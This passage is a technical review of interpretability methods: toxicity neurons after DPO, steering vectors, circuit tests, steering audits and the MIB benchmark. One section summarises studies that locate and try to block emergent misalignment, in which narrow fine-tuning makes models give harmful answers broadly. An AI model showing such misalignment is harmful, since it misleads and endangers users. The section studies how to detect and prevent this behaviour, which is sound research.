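Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO reduces toxicity by making toxic neurons less active. In the original model, they set the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Lee and colleagues had correctly observed in the earlier study that toxic neurons become less active, but comparing activations didn't measure how much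 this reduced toxicity.

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the probe's direction had changed. It had fallen for 52% to 58% of neurons and risen for the others, leaving a small net reduction. They divided the neurons whose contribution had fallen into four groups, according to whether the neuron's output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Then they patched the groups into the original model one after another. In Llama-3.1-8B this gave:

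| Neurons set to their activations after DPO | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | – |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 0.488 | 3% |
| … plus away from toxicity, negative | 0.465 | 12% |
| … plus towards toxicity, negative | 0.391 | 41% |
| … plus away from toxicity, positive | 0.278 | 85% |
| DPO itself | 0.241 | 100% |

The four groups contributed about equally along the probe's direction, but patching the first added 3 points and patching the last added 44. That doesn't make the last group the most important, because a toxicity score may hardly change until the combined shift is large enough to change which words the model writes. Whichever group is patched last could therefore appear to have the largest effect. The 3% figure for the toxic neurons is weaker evidence for the same reason. Patching those neurons from the original model into the tuned one instead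 would show how much of the reduction depends on them.

Like direct logit attribution, measuring along the probe's direction misses effects that pass through later layers. The reduction appeared to grow towards the output, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because they took the probe from the final layer.

The evidence that DPO's effect is spread across many neurons is stronger than the evidence that those neurons form four distinct groups. Together the groups contain more than half of all MLP neurons, and selecting only neurons that moved away from toxicity makes a large effect more likely. In GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did. But the researchers also matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama, 0.241, without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of its neurons by 1% each in the direction that reduces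 toxicity, which reduced language quality somewhat.

### Reproducing reinforcement learning with vectors

Another way to study fine-tuning is to see how much of its effect a simpler intervention can reproduce. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of four models and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as when they trained all its weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.6% to 73.8%, compared with 78.9% for full training. Answers had to be in a particular format to count, so part of Qwen's improvement probably came from learning the format.

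The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens skills the base model already has. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that full training works the same way as the vectors.

In a later study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues measured average accuracy over six maths benchmarks. It was 14.3% before training, 43.8% after full training and 42.9% with a vector at every layer. A single vector gave 35.1% at the first layer, 40.1% at layer 16 and 29.4% at the last. Two late layers reached only about 21%, which the study traced to the way a subsequent normalisation step treats the vectors. If almost any layer can supply most of the gain, we can't infer from the best one where full training made its changes.

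Part of the gain from full training has little to do with new reasoning. The untrained model scored 14.3% when it chose words at random according to their probabilities, and 24.8% when it always chose the most likely word. This change in how words were chosen produced more than a third of the gain from full training.

### Broad changes after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad financial advice, for example, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions.

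*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. For each tuned model, it first picks an intermediate layer where the activations differ strongly and consistently from the base model's along a direction associated with misalignment. It then copies the output of one earlier head at a time from the tuned model into the base model and measures how much of that difference appears at the end of the prompt. With 16 heads per layer and measurement at layer 20, this means testing 320 heads. The paper warns that misalignment may first arise at a different layer from the one where the direction is measured. It ranks heads by how much of the activation difference they reproduce, so a highly ranked head may still have little effect on the model's answers. The paper does not test MLP blocks, which were important for toxicity.

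*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising certain changes at layer 20 during training. After two epochs of training on financial data, about 32% of answers were misaligned anyway. To find out where the behaviour had re-emerged, the researchers moved the tuned model's activations closer to the base model's, one layer at a time. This reduced misalignment more at layers before 20 than at layer 20 or later. No answers were incoherent and none were refusals, so damage to the model doesn't explain the reduction.

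Early patches may have had a larger effect because training bypassed the penalty through the earlier layers. The patching method could also explain the result if the patch covered only the prompt, as the paper's term "prefix-only patching" suggests. While writing its answer, the model attends to the prompt's activations at every layer. A patch at layer 5 changes those activations in all the layers above, including many that a patch at layer 25 would leave as they were. Early patches could therefore have a larger effect even if the important changes were spread evenly across the layers. Patching the answer's tokens as well would help to separate the two explanations.

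### Size of the change and size of the effect

The quickest way to rank layers after fine-tuning is by how much their weights changed, for example by the norm of the difference between the old and new matrices. The survey by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes ranking by magnitude, which identifies candidates, from causal attribution, which measures the effect on the output. The two can disagree because the effect of a weight change is proportional to the input the weight multiplies. A change of 0.5 in a weight whose input is typically 0.01 changes the output by 0.005, while a change of only 0.02 in a weight whose input is typically 3 changes it by 0.06.

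In the GPT-2 toxicity study, the unembedding matrix differed by less than 0.001 after fine-tuning, while other parameters differed by less than 0.00001 on average. Ranking parts of the model by the size of this difference might therefore have put the unembedding matrix first, although it plays no part in Lee and colleagues' explanation.

Ranking layers by how far fine-tuning moved their activations takes the inputs into account, but it has the same problem as cross-model patching: each layer's activations also reflect changes made in earlier layers. *Alignment is Localized* relates these distances to the gain in reward using LASSO, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Distances in neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, so LASSO may keep one layer and drop its neighbour almost arbitrarily.

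A better quick estimate multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight:

$$S_{\text{tuned}}-S_{\text{base}}\approx\sum_{\ell}\nabla_{W_\ell}S\cdot\left(W_\ell^{\text{tuned}}-W_\ell^{\text{base}}\right)$$

This is attribution patching applied to weights. In the toy model, the gradients at the base weights give 2 for layer 1 and 1 for layer 2, missing the 1 point that comes from changing both layers together. Averaging the gradients along a straight line from the base weights to the fine-tuned ones gives 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to the true rise of 4.

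The direct test is to restore one layer's original weights in the tuned model and measure how much of the new behaviour disappears. Resetting layer 1 of the toy model removes 75% of the rise, and resetting layer 2 removes 50%. As with other total effects, these overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. The test changes only the chosen layer's own weights, so unlike swapping activations, it doesn't attribute changes in lower layers to that layer.

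## Checking that a claimed location holds up

An analysis usually ends with the claim that certain heads or layers produce a behaviour, or that adding a vector at some layer changes the behaviour for a stated reason. To judge the claim, readers need to know whether a less interesting explanation would also account for the results.

### Random sets of components

In an invented example, a researcher claims that ten of a model's 144 heads, all in layers 8 and 9, make it answer "London" to prompts about Big Ben. Attribution patching produces a heat map where these ten heads are dark and nearly all the others are white. Replacing the ten heads' outputs with their averages on other text lowers the logit difference between "London" and "Paris" from 3.0 to 2.1, which seems to confirm the map.

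The researcher then does the same with 100 random sets of ten heads. The median drop is 0.8, and 38 of the sets lower the score by at least 0.9. The dark heads therefore matter little more than ten heads picked at random, and the claim fails. The claim would have passed if the dark heads had lowered the score by 2.5 and no random set had come close to that.

The map can look striking even when all the effects are small, because plotting programs usually scale the colours to the largest value, whether that is 2 points or 0.02. The gradient estimates may also be far off, as Zhang and Wang found on factual prompts, so a sensible next step is to check the dark cells with exact patching.

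It matters which layers the random sets of heads come from. If sets drawn from all layers lower the score by 0.2 and sets drawn only from layers 8 and 9 lower it by 0.8, those layers are important but the choice of heads within them is not.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this control into a statistical test. They build random circuits by adding random paths from the embeddings to the output until each one has a given number of connections. To pass, a claimed circuit must be more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of them.

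Larger random circuits make the test harder to pass, because they are more likely to contain the whole claimed circuit. Two published circuits in GPT-2 Small, one for "John and Mary" prompts and one for completing a date range with a later year, beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from very small models beat random circuits with 30% of the connections.

A circuit can pass this test and still contain parts it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the date circuit, and about a fifth of those in the names circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

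### Removing the claimed set

If a circuit is solely responsible for a behaviour, the rest of the model, called the circuit's complement, should be unable to produce it. Shi and colleagues tested whether the complement's score still varies with the full model's score from prompt to prompt. They tested four published circuits, and only the one for continuing a repeated sequence passed. For the other three, some relevant information remained outside the circuit.

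In a less strict version of the test, a circuit passes if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from outside the circuit being tested, and three passed when they came from the whole model.

The results depended on how Shi and colleagues removed components. When they replaced activations with those from a prompt with replaced words, removing the entire model did less damage on the names and date tasks than removing only the claimed circuit. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. One possible reason is that replacing every activation reproduces an ordinary run on the other prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes activations from two prompts. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

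Shi and colleagues also tested whether a circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often. None of the four published circuits passed, but two circuits built into models by hand did. This test and the complement test assume that the circuit is good until the data show otherwise, so a circuit can pass simply because there are too few prompts. They did not measure how often that happens.

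### Random vectors and new prompts

For steering, the corresponding control is a random vector of equal length. In the earlier emotion study, the joy vector at layer 27 hardly outperformed this control. Outperforming a random vector is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, such a vector has only a small component along the few directions that affect the answer.

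As a harder control, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used random vectors drawn from the directions that most affect a model's choice between answer letters. These vectors changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the corresponding part of the steering vector did (0.091 versus 0.103 on a measure of divergence), but moved them much less towards the letter the steering vector was meant to favour (0.009 versus 0.207). The steering vector's effect therefore depended on its particular direction.

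New prompts should differ from the original ones in whatever respect the claim is supposed to generalise. For example, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localisation methods, has a private test set of "John and Mary" prompts whose names and objects appear in none of the public prompts. A claim passes if the effect is about as large on the new prompts as on the original ones, and fails if it shrinks towards the effect of the random control. The outcome can be unclear if the test set is small.

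### A second score and a second corruption method

An intervention can raise its intended score while making the text worse. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards simple topics on 210 open-ended prompts, and measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the answers were. The interventions often reduced coherence and did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. A written instruction is therefore a useful baseline for claims that steering is practical.

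Gao and colleagues found that two ways of scoring a steering vector can lead to opposite conclusions. They tested published vectors in two Llama-2 chat models, first on multiple-choice questions and then on free-form answers, which three language models rated from 0 to 10. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not measurably increase refusals in the written answers (a change of −0.13, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.18). The flattery vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers 1.11 points more flattering. The two tests used different steering strengths, which may explain part of the disagreement.

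For patching, the equivalent check is to repeat the analysis with another kind of corruption, such as patching in average activations instead of activations from a second prompt. A location passes if the same components stand out. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that even changing the amount of noise added to the embeddings produced different circuits in GPT-2 Small. They point out that changing the corruption changes the question being tested. A failure may therefore mean only that the claim holds for one kind of corruption, which the report should specify.

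### Following the meaning or the letter

In a multiple-choice test, a steering vector may favour a letter instead of an answer. An August 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues separates these possibilities by keeping the vector fixed and changing the answer key. It mainly uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer.

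The original prompts listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers averaged the residual stream for each label at this last position, about three quarters of the way through each of four models, and subtracted one label's average from another's. Adding the resulting vector at the same place should move the model's answer from one label to the other, for example from "taboo" to "expected".

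They then changed the key, for instance so that A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal. A vector tied to the meanings should now raise the log-likelihood of A relative to B, while one tied to the letters should still raise that of C relative to A. The table shows both shifts, averaged over models and pairs of labels, after subtracting the average effect of random vectors of equal length.

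| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under all five new keys, the shift towards the original letter was larger than the shift towards the meaning. The shift towards the meaning was largest in the fifth row, where A still stood for taboo. Two of the three kinds of vector steer away from taboo, so in that row a lower score for A supports both the letter explanation and the meaning explanation.

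In these prompts, each letter always appeared in the same row, so the vector might have followed the row. To separate the two, the researchers combined all six keys with three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, for a total of 108 conditions. Suppose X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the prompt lists them in the order Z, X, Y. The vector from taboo to expected should then:

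- raise X relative to Y if it follows the meaning
- raise Z relative to X if it follows the symbol's place in the alphabet, because the vector originally favoured the third symbol over the first
- raise Y relative to Z if it follows the row, because the vector originally favoured the third row over the first.

| Model | Meaning | Place of the symbol | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
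| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol's position had the largest effect in three of the four models, while the meaning had the largest effect in Qwen. Much of the effect depended on the literal letters. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3.

The pattern remained when the researchers kept only pairs that a model answered correctly under all six keys without steering. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the models were poor at the task, with average accuracies of only 47% to 51% where guessing would give 33%.

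To find the part of the vector responsible, they computed gradients of the logit differences between the letters A, B and C at the steering position. They then found the 4 to 16 directions that captured at least 90% of these gradients on validation prompts, and split the steering vector into the part along these directions and the rest. The part along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the original letters, while the rest kept 1.0%.

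With the part tied to the answer letters removed, the steering vector moved the answer towards the intended meaning even less than the whole vector did, and rescaling it to the original length hardly helped. A vector made only from the average gradients, scaled to the same length, had nearly twice the full vector's effect on the letters. The steering gain could therefore come largely from a direct push on the answer letters.

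The researchers also tried taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the prompt lists the answers. This reduced the effect on the original letters by 98%, but also more than halved the already small effect on the meaning.

A second steering method, which changes selected attention heads, also favoured the letters on NormBank in the three models where it worked. The original method favoured them on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, although Qwen again favoured the meaning. But on Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, OK or good, the average over models favoured the meaning under all five new keys. For that task, the researchers steered three of the four models about halfway through their layers. At that depth the meaning had a slight advantage on NormBank too, so the difference may come from the layer as much as from the task.

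To pass this audit, a vector should shift the answer towards the intended meaning under every key. A gain under the original key alone doesn't show that the vector changed the model's judgement.

### Repeating the analysis

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small varies between prompts. With exact patching, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the mean takes an average over 25 independent prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and over 100 if it equals the mean.

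They then searched for circuits in three models, each time drawing 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit. The overlap averaged 0.56, roughly that of two 100-connection circuits that share 72 connections. With newly generated datasets or reworded prompts, it was about 0.8.

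Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For the date task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same gradient method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer one location to the other.

For the names task in the same model, one pair of circuits shared only one connection. This low overlap is less informative because every circuit found for that task gave a different output from the model on at least 69% of prompts, and two circuits that both fail to reproduce the behaviour wouldn't be expected to share many connections.

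Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They acknowledge that this average treats all connections alike and could hide a stable core. Reporting how often each component appears is therefore also useful for planning an intervention. A head found in 98 of 100 circuits is a reasonable target even if the connections around it vary from one circuit to another.

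### Comparing methods on a benchmark

These checks test individual claims, whereas Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares the methods that produce them. Its tasks involve names, arithmetic, the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The benchmark plots their faithfulness, the share of the full effect that remains, against size and computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, which is higher when circuits strongly favour the right answer. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower when circuits behave like the full model. A faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would give an excellent performance ratio of 1.5 but a poor distance of 0.5.

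The table shows the distance for selected methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Easy science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
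| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

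The scores depend little on very small circuits, because size is measured on a linear scale from 0 to 1 and circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of that range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included half the model's connections, and then improved linearly to full recovery, would have a distance of 0.75, close to the result for random circuits.

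The ranking also depends on the kind of corruption. On the names task in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 when it used activations from a second prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark tests circuits with activations from a second prompt.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a single variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search was generally the strongest method, and it produced the expected answer in 65% of such tests at Llama's best layer. No method reached 50% at Gemma's best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. A learned patch can change the output more than the model's own state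 does, so a high score is only partial evidence that a method has found where the model represents the variable.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that later entries improved some of the circuit scores. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the performance ratio for names in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 1.85 with integrated gradients over inputs. Such circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, so they explain its normal behaviour poorly, though they may be useful for finding components to strengthen.

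Another team resampled the training prompts, dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and changed how it selected the remaining connections. The method's distances were among the best in most settings, but often by only 0.01. On colour questions in Llama, its distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching. That task's 110 training prompts may be too few for resampling to work well.

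### What a report should state

A reader should be able to repeat the experiment and see what the result was compared with. The example below uses invented numbers and continues the earlier case of steering Gemma-2-2B towards positive reviews. A report on a circuit would give the corruption method and the circuit's size instead of the steering strength, and its controls would include random circuits, the circuit's complement and the overlap between resampled circuits.

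| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-2B, base version |
| Position | Every token of the prompt and the response |
| Layer | Residual stream after layer 14, counting from 0; chosen from five layers on 200 other prompts |
| Dose | 0.20 times the length of the residual stream |
| Score | Share of reviews that a classifier rates positive: 68% |
| Baseline | 31% without steering, 90% with a written instruction |
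| Number of prompts | 200, used only for this test |
| Controls | 27% to 36% with 20 random vectors of equal length; prediction loss on unrelated text up by 0.05 per token |
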